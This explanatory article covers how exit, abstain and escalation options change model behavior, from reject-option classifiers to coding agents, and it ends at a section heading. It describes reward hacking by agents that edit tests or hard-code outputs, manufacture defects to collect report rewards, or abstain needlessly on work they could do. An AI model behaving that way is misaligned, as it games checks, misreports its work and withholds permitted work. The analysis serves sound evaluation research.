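# How adding an exit or abstain action changes a model's other behavior

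## What is an exit option, and how can its effect on other behavior be measured?

An exit option is any action that lets an AI model stop or decline a task instead of completing it. A program that reads X-rays may withhold a diagnosis and pass the image to a doctor. A chatbot may answer "I don't know", and a coding agent may report that its tests are broken and return the task to the user. Developers usually add these options to prevent errors in the cases where the model exits, but they can also change how the model behaves when it doesn't exit. A model that can always quit might put less work into hard problems. It might also stop faking results, since it has an honest way to end a task it cannot finish.

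A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "benign" or "malignant". In reinforcement learning, a model (called an agent) tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or send messages over many steps. Training on a score can lead to reward hacking, which is getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, identifies two such shortcuts in coding, which are writing the expected outputs directly into the program and editing the tests.

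### Forms of exit

The oldest form of exit option is a classifier's reject option, which Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace back to work from 1970. In their description, a predictor *h* proposes a label for the input *x*, and a rejector *r* scores whether that label is safe to release. If the score is above zero, the model outputs *h(x)*. Otherwise it outputs ∅, which means "no label". A rejector can withhold a label because the input is ambiguous, such as a scan on which two diseases look alike, or because it is novel, such as a scan from a machine unlike any in the training data.

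A language model usually abstains in words. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner asks how much Prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The model should ask for the weight or decline to name a dose.

Agents also need an exit that stops their actions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) adds a quit action to the actions an agent is permitted to take, and quitting ends the task at once. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to grant delivery access to Alice Smith. The instruction is ambiguous, and quitting keeps the agent from letting in the wrong person. The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a termination action, which ends the episode early. For instance, a simulated robot that has to cross a ledge could stop where it stands and score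 zero instead of risking the penalty for a fall.

A model bails when it leaves a conversation through a tool, string or prompt provided for that purpose. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) compared a tool the model can call, a fixed string it can print, and an inserted question asking whether it wants to leave. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 has had a tool for leaving conversations since 2025. The tool's description begins "Use this tool to end the conversation."

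An escalation channel is a tool that lets an agent report a problem with its task to someone in charge. Gomez gave coding agents a tool for reporting defects in the test setup to an independent authority. The tool in *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ends the run and files a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence for it and the help the agent needs.

A model abstains when it declines to give an answer, typically because it lacks the knowledge or because the question lacks a detail. It refuses when it declines because of what the request asks for, such as instructions for building a bomb that it could explain. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, and counts ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and conflicts with human values as grounds for it. Kirichenko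 and colleagues exclude refusals on policy, safety or copyright grounds. This narrower usage is better for asking whether an "I don't know" option changes what a model refuses.

The two may still share internal mechanisms. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) took pairs of near-identical queries, one of which called for declining, and computed the average difference in the model's internal activations separately for ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests. Adding any one of these three differences to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small model, also changed how often it declined the other kinds of query. It is therefore plausible that training a model to decline one kind of query changes how often it declines another, though steering a model's activations is not the same as training it.

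### Replacement and spillover

Suppose a coding agent gets ten tasks, three of which have broken tests. Without an exit, it fakes a pass on those three, but when given an escalation channel, it reports them instead. This is a *replacement effect*, in which the agent takes the exit on a task instead of doing what it otherwise would have done. With the channel available, the agent might also write more careless code on the other seven tasks, or check its code more thoroughly. This is a *spillover effect*, a change in behavior on tasks or runs where the agent does not take the exit.

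Spillover is harder to measure because models do not exit at random. The runs in which an agent carried on are likely to be the easier ones, so comparing them with all the runs of an agent that had no exit will make the exit look more beneficial than it is. The comparison has to use the same tasks with and without the exit. Chen and colleagues did this with 102 software repair tasks in which the bug was the only thing broken. Across eight models, adding the escalation tool and its instructions changed the repair success rate by at most 3.9 percentage points in either direction, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The tool had large effects on tasks with an obstacle that only outside help could remove.

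The effect of an exit also depends on whether the model was trained with it. Offering the option only at test time leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing it restores the old behavior. Training with an exit changes the weights, and the effects can persist after the option is removed. Hendrickx and colleagues draw a similar distinction for classifiers. In sequential learning, engineers typically fit the rejector to a finished predictor, while in simultaneous learning the two are trained together and influence each other. A rejector added to a finished predictor cannot change the labels the predictor proposes, so spillover is impossible. Whether spillover occurs under joint training is an open question.

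An option offered only at test time can still have a large effect. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three language models true/false logic questions and then added "Unknown" as a third choice. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, although every question had a definite answer. When an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it nearly as often. The same addition had very little effect on questions with four answer choices. Some abstentions that look like a model recognizing its limits are therefore reactions to the list of choices.

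### Why accuracy on answered cases misleads

Researchers often report how accurate a model is on the cases it answers. Suppose a model gets 90% of 60 easy questions right and 30% of 40 hard ones. It has 54 + 12 = 66 correct answers out of 100, an accuracy of 66%. If it can abstain and does so on all 40 hard questions, it still gets 54 of the 60 easy ones right, but its accuracy on answered cases is 90%.

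The score has risen by 24 points, to 90%, with no change in the model's skill, care or effort. The whole gain is a replacement effect, in which 40 abstentions have replaced 28 wrong answers and 12 right ones. That may well be a good trade, but the higher score is not evidence that the model has become better at answering, and it does not account for the 12 correct answers that users no longer receive. It also leaves out *coverage*, the share of cases the model answers, which has dropped from 100% to 60%.

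*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports a test of eight models on Arctic science. ChatGPT Astra had the highest accuracy on the questions it answered, at 54%, compared with 26% to 38% for the others. It also abstained on 63% of the questions for which a correct choice was available.

One remedy is to compare models at equal coverage. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a curve that plots accuracy on the answered cases against the share of cases rejected, so that a model gains nothing just by answering less. The curve still depends on two abilities, answering correctly and telling correct answers from incorrect ones. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) measured these separately while training models for accuracy alone. The models consistently got better at answering correctly, but sometimes got worse at telling their correct answers from their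 incorrect ones. The combined result still improved in 28 of 36 configurations.

A total score can also hide which correct answers a model lost. If a model abstains on some questions it used to answer correctly but answers others better, its net score may barely change. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) therefore counts each lost answer. After ordinary fine-tuning on abstention examples, a model lost 140 of 5,626 formerly correct answers (2.5%) on one set of images and 4 of 912 (0.4%) on another, so the share lost differed about sixfold between the two sets.

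### The forced-answer test

The *forced-answer test* is a direct way to see how a model would answer the questions it skips. It removes the exit at test time, so the model must answer everything. In the worked example, suppose developers have trained the model with an abstain option, and it now skips the 40 hard questions. They would remove the option and score the model again.

If the model still gets 30% of the hard questions right, training with the exit has not changed its ability on them. If it gets 15%, it has lost skill on hard questions or stopped trying to solve them, and the abstentions were hiding the decline. If accuracy on the 60 easy questions falls, say from 90% to 80%, the effect has spilled over to questions the model never stopped answering, and that drop should be visible with the exit in place too.

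Forty questions would be too few to draw a firm conclusion. The difference between 30% and 15% is six correct answers, about one and a half times what chance alone would typically produce, so a test needs several hundred hard cases. Results also vary between runs of the same model. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) ran untrained copies of several small models twice on questions about social stereotypes, changing only the random seed. Depending on the model, from less than 1% to 27% of the abstentions in one run became stereotyped answers in the other. To show that training changed a model's abstentions, a study has to find a change larger than this variation between runs.

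The test also needs a reference point, such as the accuracy expected from guessing. When Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" choice and reran the questions on which models had picked it, the models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. So they had been declining some questions they could answer. A low score is harder to interpret. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a question-answering system that could abstain when its search results looked insufficient. When forced to answer in those cases, it did much worse than on the rest. The search results may really have been insufficient, or the system may never have learned to use difficult ones.

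To find out whether a model could have answered the questions it declined, researchers can score a second model that had no reason to abstain in training on the same questions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes this comparison for models trained with different penalties for wrong answers. On a mathematics benchmark, the model with no penalty solved a third of the problems that a moderately penalized model had declined. A model trained with a penalty ten times the value of a right answer declined about a third of all problems, and the unpenalized model solved 75.2% of those. Over-abstention means taking the exit on tasks the model could have done well enough to be worth attempting. Whether these exits count as over-abstention depends on the exit reward, which is the score for taking the exit relative to the scores for right and wrong answers. At the tenfold penalty, even with 75.2% of the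 answers right, the errors would have lost more points than the right answers earned.

A poor forced score can mean that the model has lost a skill or only the habit of using it, and a little further training can help show which. Park and colleagues gave one of their models about 100 more training steps in which only correct answers earned reward, and its average score with the exit disabled rose by 0.7 points. Such a quick recovery suggests a mismatch between training and test more than a missing ability. They also found damage from the training itself. When they left out the examples meant to discourage needless abstention, the average score fell by 2.6 points, even though the model could not abstain in the test.

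### The four-cell comparison

A single experiment can measure these effects. Two copies of a model are trained on the same tasks for the same time, one with the exit and one without, and each is then tested both with and without it. For the copy trained without the exit, the difference between its two tests is the effect of merely offering the option. The difference between the two copies when both are tested without the exit is the effect of training with it that remains after it is removed. Testing the copy trained with the exit while the exit is available shows how the model would behave in use.

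Rath comes closest to filling all four. He fine-tuned versions of a small language model on ordinary instructions, and for some versions he mixed in examples whose correct answer was "unknown". He then gave each version 2,376 answerable school science questions, with and without the choice "Cannot be determined".

| Training | Right, no exit offered | Right, exit offered | Exit taken |
|---|---|---|---|
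| No added "unknown" examples | 76% | 76% | 3% |
| 1% "unknown" examples | 77% | 34% | 63% |
| 5% paired examples, with a teacher model's answers | 34% | 1% | 99% |

The version in the middle row has kept its knowledge but abstains anyway. It is about 92% accurate on the questions it still answers, so someone who saw only that figure would think training had improved it. The version in the bottom row has lost ability, as the forced-answer column shows. If they were tested only with the exit available, both versions would look cautious.

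The comparison has to cover both solvable and unsolvable tasks, because exiting can only look harmful if every task has a solution, and only helpful if none does. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of agent tasks that differ in one detail, such as a missing parameter or a failing tool, so that the agent should act on one version and abstain on the other. An agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so one that always acts or always abstains scores zero. Tasks with no legitimate solution also expose shortcuts, because an agent can't pass them any other way. *The Troy Moment* (2026) uses such tasks to study what makes an agent stop, escalate or cheat.

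The test problems should also include some that only look unsolvable. Chen and colleagues included faults that clear after a retry or two. In ten runs, the agent filed a ticket without changing any code, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls.

Most studies fill only some of these cells. Bonagiri and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Gomez did not retrain any models, so their results only cover exits offered at test time. Gomez tested four conditions, but they vary the escalation tool and a written policy against cheating, so they don't match the cells above. Park and colleagues trained with an exit and ran their main tests without one. Rath's experiment with science questions fills every cell, but only for solvable tasks, and its small model learned to abstain through examples rather than reward.

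## When does it pay to exit, and what does that do to effort and cheating?

The four-cell comparison measures how an exit changed a model's behavior. A short calculation can predict the change if the model always picks the option with the highest expected score, meaning the score it would average over many similar tasks.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should withhold a label, first in 1957 and then more fully in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In the usual statement of Chow's rule, a correct label has no penalty, an error has a penalty of 1, and withholding a label has a smaller penalty. The classifier should withhold the label when its chance of error is greater than the penalty for withholding. If that penalty is 0.2, it should withhold the label when it is less than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*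 (2020) points out that the classifier doesn't need the exact probability. It only has to know which side of 80% it is on, since being 88% sure and being 96% sure lead to the same decision.

The same reasoning works for points. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer scores −L, and taking the exit scores r, which is the exit reward. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected score for answering is

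q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−L) = q(1 + L) − L.

Answering beats exiting when this is greater than r. Solving for q gives the threshold t:

answer only if q > t, where t = (r + L) / (1 + L).

If exiting scores zero, t is 50% when a wrong answer loses one point (L = 1) and 75% when it loses three (L = 3). With the three-point penalty, a model that is 70% sure should exit, because answering would score 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average.

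Under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, L and r are both zero, so t is zero and any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

A developer can raise the threshold t by penalizing errors or by rewarding the exit. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two are equivalent for the decision to answer or abstain. For example, a penalty of 3 with an exit worth 0 gives the same 75% threshold as no penalty with an exit worth 0.75. But the two have different effects on effort and cheating.

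### How an exit changes the return to effort

Chow's rule treats the chance of being right as fixed, but a model can often raise it by reasoning for longer or running more tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose effort raises the model's chance of success from p0 to p1 but reduces its score by c points, perhaps because the developer deducts points for long responses. The return to effort is the gain in expected score before subtracting c, and the model makes the effort if this return is greater than c.

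Without an exit, the model has to answer whether or not it tries, so the return is (p1 − p0)(1 + L). With an exit, the return depends on where the threshold falls:

- If p0 is already above t, the model answers either way. The exit is irrelevant and the return stays at (p1 − p0)(1 + L).
- If p0 is below t and p1 is above it, a model that doesn't try will exit and collect r. The return is p1(1 + L) − L − r, which equals (p1 − t)(1 + L). This is smaller than before, because t is greater than p0.
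- If p1 is also below t, the model exits even after trying, and the return is zero.

Suppose a hard task has p0 = 0.2 and p1 = 0.6, a wrong answer loses one point, exiting scores zero and effort subtracts 0.3 points. The threshold is 50%. Without the exit, the return to effort is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, well above 0.3, so the model tries. With the exit, the return is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which is below 0.3, so the model exits without trying.

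Over 100 such tasks, the developer would get 100 exits instead of 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, and the task score would fall from 20 points to zero. The model would still do better by exiting, because its average score net of effort rises from −0.1 to 0. Trying is as productive as before, but the model can now avoid the effort by exiting for a score of zero, instead of guessing carelessly for an average of −0.6.

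This is a replacement effect, in the terms of the previous section. The calculation predicts no spillover on tasks where p0 is above t. But it treats each task separately, while training on one task changes weights that the model uses on all of them.

An exit that is still open after an attempt can also preserve effort that an exit at the start, with no way to check the work, would remove. In the example, the model doesn't learn whether its answer is right before submitting it. Suppose instead that it can run a reliable test after trying, and can still exit if the test fails. It would then submit a right answer 60% of the time and exit the other 40%, for an expected score of 0.6. That is more than the 0.3 penalty for trying, so the model makes the attempt.

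Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, study exits in the middle of a response. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and quitting earns a reward. The model stops writing once its chance of success falls below that reward. They prove that if the chances are known exactly, this rule's expected score is at least as high as that of never quitting. In their experiments, they estimated the chances from the model's internal activations. On olympiad mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right without an exit. When it quit 90% of its attempts under this rule, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the other quitting rules they tested when quitting equally often. The results show that useful information arrives during an attempt, but the experiment didn't test whether models try harder when they can quit.

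### Why a penalty can hide the exit's effect

Developers who train models to abstain often also penalize errors. *Honesty over Accuracy*, for instance, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a negative score for a wrong answer. The option to abstain and the penalty are both changes from right-or-wrong grading, and they can have opposite effects on the model's effort.

The next example is an easier task, on which the model succeeds 55% of the time without effort and 90% with it. The table gives the return to effort under three penalties, with and without an exit worth zero.

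| Penalty for a wrong answer | Return without exit | Return with exit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 0.60 |

Suppose effort subtracts 0.5 from the model's payoff. Under right-or-wrong grading, the model doesn't try, because effort raises its expected score by only 0.35. If the developer adds both an exit and a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, that gain doubles to 0.70 and the model starts trying. The exit contributes nothing to this change. Even without effort, the model has a 55% chance of being right, which is above the 50% threshold for answering, so it never exits.

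A penalty of 3 is even more misleading. It raises the threshold to 75%, and the exit then cuts the return on effort from 1.40 to 0.60. Because 0.60 is still more than the original 0.35, researchers who compared only the old scoring with the new would wrongly conclude that the exit had made the model work harder. To separate the effect of the exit from that of the penalty, researchers need a version of the model trained with the penalty and no exit.

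The table also shows why a penalty and a rewarded exit are not interchangeable when effort is worthwhile only if its return exceeds a fixed amount. With no penalty and an exit worth 0.75, the threshold is again 75%, but the return to effort is only 0.15, a quarter of the return with a penalty of 3 and an exit worth zero. A larger penalty puts more points at stake in each answer, so the same effort is more likely to be worthwhile.

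### Displacing cheating without displacing work

Suppose a coding agent's task has broken tests that no honest solution can pass. The agent can cheat by editing the tests. If, for illustration, the developer catches this 30% of the time and deducts a point, cheating has an expected payoff of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

An honest attempt scores zero at best. Adding an exit that also scores zero changes nothing, because cheating still scores 0.4. An exit that scores 0.5 beats cheating, so an agent that maximizes its score will take it. On this calculation, letting an agent stop displaces a shortcut only if stopping scores higher than the shortcut.

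But the agent can take the same exit on tasks that aren't broken. If errors carry no penalty and the exit is worth 0.5, the agent also leaves every sound task it would solve less than half the time. On a task it would solve 45% of the time, it gives up those solutions for a certain 0.5. The exit also reduces the incentive to try. On the earlier task, where trying raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%, it cuts the return to effort from 0.4 to 0.1.

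A penalty of L for honest errors makes the conflict worse. If cheating yields a reward of k, the exit reward has to be greater than k to deter it, which pushes the chance of success needed for an attempt above (k + L)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1 and an exit reward of 0.5, the agent attempts a task only if its chance of success is above 75%.

How much honest work the developer loses depends on where cheating is possible. If the sound tasks have no shortcuts, the agent exits instead of making an honest attempt whenever its chance of honest success is below 50%. If cheating is worth 0.4 on every task, an agent without the exit would cheat whenever its chance of honest success was below 40%. Adding the exit then replaces honest attempts only between 40% and 50%, and replaces cheating below 40%. Whether an exit worth 0.5 benefits the developer therefore depends on the mix of tasks as well as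 on the agent.

Better detection reduces the exit reward the developer has to offer. If the developer caught cheating 50% of the time instead of 30%, cheating's expected payoff would drop to zero, and an exit reward slightly above zero would be enough to make exiting better than cheating. The agent would then still attempt almost every honest task.

### Paying only when the task is confirmed to be broken

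The conflict arises because the model gets the same reward for exiting a broken task as for exiting a hard one. A verified exit earns a reward only if a check confirms that the task is broken. For example, the model could be rewarded for a defect report only if a reviewer accepts it.

Suppose a confirmed report earns 0.5 and an unconfirmed one earns nothing. If the check recognizes 90% of broken tasks and wrongly confirms 10% of sound ones, reporting earns an average of 0.45 on a broken task and 0.05 on a sound one. Reporting still beats cheating on the broken task. On a sound task, with no penalty for errors, the chance of success above which attempting beats reporting falls from 50% to 5%, so the agent has reason to attempt nearly every sound task.

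This depends on an accurate check. If the check detected only 70% of broken tasks, a report would earn 0.35 on average, and cheating would again earn more. The developer could raise the reward for a report to 0.6, which would bring the average back up to 0.42, but false reports that pass the check would also earn more.

Checking reports also takes work. It may be quick to confirm that a file is missing, but showing that no correct program could pass a set of tests can take as much work as the task itself. The developer could check only some of the reports and penalize false ones. Suppose the developer checks one report in five, gives 0.5 points for each report unless it fails a check, and deducts 2 points if it does. If the checks are accurate, a false report is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 0 on average. But an agent has to be more than 80% sure that the task is broken before an honest report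 is worth more than cheating, which is worth 0.4, so checking only some reports and penalizing false ones also discourages some sincere reports.

Checking takes much less work in training, because developers can plant the defects and so already know which tasks are broken. But they can't know in advance whether an agent trained on planted defects will also report accidental ones.

A verified exit also creates an incentive to manufacture defects. An agent with permission to edit the tests could break them and report the damage, so the reviewer needs to check an untouched copy of the task. A verified exit also doesn't remove the incentive to cheat when a task is sound but beyond the agent's ability, because an honest report earns about 0.05 and cheating still earns 0.4. Rewarding "I can't do this" would fix that, but it would bring back the incentive to give up on hard tasks.

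### Where real models depart from the calculation

The threshold formula assumes that a model's estimate of its chance of being right is accurate. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses three, and exiting scores zero. A model that estimates its chance of being right at 80% will answer, because 80% is above the 75% threshold. If it is right only 60% of the time, it will lose an average of 0.6 points per question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

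In a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 4,326 factual questions, with the scoring rule stated in the prompt. The models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at stakes equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored lower than if they had abstained on every question.

Models also have habits from training that don't come from any scoring rule in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated them with an option to abstain. The prompt urged caution but gave no scores. GPT-4o behaved as if it needed about 77% confidence to answer. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 63.7% of all questions to 30.0%. The four models they analyzed abstained on between 27% and 82% of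 questions.

The same experiments support part of the calculation, because confidence did drive the decision. When the researchers altered Gemma 3 27B's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, its abstention rate moved between 7.0% and 66.5%. But the threshold did not match. In another test, the prompt told GPT-4o to answer whenever its confidence exceeded a given figure. When its confidence was 80% and the given figure was only about 46%, the instruction called for an answer, but GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer.

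One reason training may fail to instill the right threshold is that normalizing rewards can erase the size of the penalty. He, He and colleagues (2026) traced this to GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the responses are wrong answers and the other half are abstentions, the wrong answers get −1 and the abstentions get +1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is one point or nine. The model learns that abstaining is better than being wrong, but not how much better, and the right threshold depends on that difference.

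He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the largest rewards to keep training stable. The resulting 4-billion-parameter model did respond to the accuracy target in its prompt. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

Without such training, stating the scores may do little. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100, which should move the threshold from 9% to 99%. The models they tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, barely changed how often they abstained. In contrast, the models tested by Kalai and colleagues (2026) did respond to the stakes. The two studies used different models, questions and prompts, and it is unclear which of these explains the conflicting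 results. Neither study covers models released in 2026.

Wang and colleagues also applied the threshold for the models, using each model's stated confidence to decide which answers to keep. At penalties of 10 or more on a very hard exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. Abstaining on every question would still have scored higher, at zero, because applying the threshold exactly doesn't correct for overconfidence.

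Small changes in wording can affect abstention more than the stated scores do. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at a stated threshold of 75%. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also trained one model to follow stated thresholds. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but after the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words" it answered more than 90%. An experiment that changes the exit reward therefore has to keep the rest of the prompt fixed, or the wording alone could produce the result.

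## Does a reject option change what a classifier learns?

A classifier uses the same weights for every image, so training it with a reject option could change how well it labels the images it never rejects. Researchers can easily check for this with the forced-answer test. The classifier scores every label even when it rejects an image, so they can ignore the rejections, take the highest-scoring label for each image, and measure accuracy on the full set, called accuracy at 100% coverage.

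### A threshold added after training

The simplest reject option uses the classifier's own confidence. Most neural-network classifiers end with a softmax, which turns their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The highest of these probabilities is called the *softmax response*. The system withholds the label when the softmax response falls below a threshold chosen by the engineer. This threshold doesn't change the network's weights, so it can only have a replacement effect.

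How much such a system gains depends on how well it ranks the images. If a classifier gets 80% of images right, a perfect ranking would put all its errors last. Accuracy on answered images would then be 100% at any coverage up to 80%, and 80/90, or about 89%, at 90% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Part of the gap comes from ambiguous images and models too limited for the task, and part comes from poor ranking. Rescaling the confidence scores, a common remedy for overconfidence, does little to improve the ranking. If a rescaling turns 95% into 85% and 90% into 75%, the images stay in the same order, so the system rejects the same ones at a given coverage. The methods that helped were those that could reorder the images, for instance by using more of the network's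 internal features.

### Who loses when coverage falls

A replacement effect can help some groups and harm others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) added confidence thresholds to ordinary classifiers on five datasets of photos, X-rays and text, each with a misleading cue. In the chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lung already had a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to look for the tube and miss patients who hadn't been treated yet.

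On all five datasets, average accuracy on answered cases rose as coverage fell, but the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage often gained little or nothing. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group went from 77% to 95%. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair color in celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell.

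Abstaining can lower a classifier's accuracy on the cases it still answers. When there are two possible labels, the classifier is right on about half of the cases a threshold rejects first. In a group of 100 cases with 80 right answers, rejecting ten right and ten wrong raises accuracy from 80% to 87.5% (70 of 80). In a group with only 40 right answers, the same rejections lower accuracy from 40% to 37.5% (30 of 80). Jones and colleagues proved more generally that, for confidence distributions with a symmetric, roughly bell-like shape, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy for a group that starts above 50% and steadily worsens it for a group that starts below.

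Group DRO, the repair tested, changes how the classifier learns but leaves the threshold rule alone. It trains the classifier to minimize the *loss* (the number that training tries to reduce) of whichever group is doing worst. On all five datasets, the worst group's accuracy rose as coverage fell for classifiers trained this way. The method requires a group label for each training example, which developers often lack.

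### SelectiveNet

A reject option trained jointly with the classifier can change the labels the classifier predicts. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) uses an exam analogy to argue for joint training. The exam has ten questions, one per topic, and students choose five to answer. Alice studies only the five easiest topics, while Bob studies all ten. Alice should get the higher grade, but she would do badly if she had to answer questions on the other five topics.

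SelectiveNet is a network with a shared body and three output parts, or heads:

1. The prediction head proposes a label.
2. The selection head gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the network releases the label only if the score is high enough.
3. The auxiliary head also predicts the label, but engineers use it only in training.

The loss for the first two heads is an average of the prediction losses, weighted by the selection scores. The network could lower this loss by selecting only a handful of easy images, so Geifman and El-Yaniv added a penalty of 32 times the square of any shortfall from a target coverage. A network with a target of 70% that selects only 60% incurs a penalty of 32 × 0.1² = 0.32.

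The weighting reduces what the prediction head learns from hard images. For example, two images might have prediction losses of 0.1 and 3, with a target coverage of 50%. With equal weights, the average loss is 1.55. If the selection head scores them 0.9 and 0.1, coverage is still 50%, but the hard image has 10% of the weight instead of half, and the average loss falls to 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.39.

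The auxiliary head counteracts this. It learns from every image at equal weight, and its loss counts for half of the total, so the shared body keeps learning from images that the selection head rejects. Geifman and El-Yaniv considered this head essential. Without it, they wrote, the network would focus on part of the training set before learning basic visual features, and would overfit to the wrong part.

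"SelectiveNet: A Deep Neural Network with an Integrated Reject Option" compares SelectiveNet with an ordinary network that rejects images below a confidence threshold. Both were tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. When each answered 80% of the images, SelectiveNet got 0.86% of those images wrong and the ordinary network got 1.05% wrong. At 70%, the error rates were 0.32% and 0.42%, or about 22 and 29 errors among 7,000 answered images. Both networks answered the same share of images, so SelectiveNet's lower error rate didn't come from answering fewer. But the comparison can't show whether SelectiveNet labelled images better or only chose better which ones to answer. The paper lists the same 6.79% error for every method when all images are answered, so it also doesn't show how SelectiveNet would do on the images it rejects.

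### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, made "reject" one of the labels. Their classifier divides its probability among the ordinary labels and one extra output, much as a gambler divides money between bets on horses and cash kept in hand. A winning bet pays *o* times the stake. If the true label is *y*, the loss is

−log(p_y + p_reject / o).

When p_reject is zero, the loss is −log(p_y), the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers. Probability placed on "reject" earns partial credit, 1/o as much as the same probability on the true label.

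The derivative of the loss shows how this credit affects learning. Before the softmax, the network has a raw score for each label, and each training step pushes the true label's score up in proportion to the derivative. Under cross-entropy the push is 1 − p_y. With the reject output it becomes

w − p_y, where w = p_y / (p_y + p_reject / o).

Here w is the true label's share of the total credit. If most of the credit comes from "reject", both w and the push are small.

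Suppose o = 2 and, on a hard image, the network gives 10% to the true label, 60% to "reject" and 30% to wrong labels. The total credit is 0.1 + 0.6/2 = 0.4, so w is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the push on the true label is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15. If we remove the reject output and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 1, the true label has 25% and the push is 0.75, five times as large. With the reject output, the score for "reject" also gets an upward push of 0.15, so this training step encourages rejecting the image as much as labelling it correctly. On an easy image, with 90% on the true label and 5% on "reject", the push on the true label is about 0.07 with the reject output and 0.05 without it, so the weakening is concentrated on hard images.

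Every image is hard at the start of training, so a network can lower its loss faster by rejecting them all than by learning to classify them. A network that spreads its probability evenly over ten labels has a loss of log 10, or 2.30, while one that always rejects has a loss of log o, or 0.79 when o is 2.2. Rejecting everything therefore cuts the loss by two-thirds, even though the network has learned nothing about the images. Liu and colleagues (2019) saw this on CIFAR-10, where networks trained with o below 6.3 ended up abstaining on every image. This is an extreme spillover effect, since the reject option keeps the network from learning the task at all.

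To avoid this collapse, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained with ordinary cross-entropy for the first 100 passes through the data and then switched to the new loss. By then the network could recognize most images, so rejecting them all would reduce the loss less. The best CIFAR-10 network trained this way, with o set to 2.2, had an error of 6.12% at full coverage, compared with 6.79% for the ordinary network. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the errors were 3.24% and 3.21%. The reject option did no visible harm once training had got past the early collapse, but the CIFAR-10 difference is weak evidence that it improved the classifier, because the baseline figures came from Geifman and El-Yaniv's paper and Liu and colleagues tuned o for their own method.

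### Better labels or better selection?

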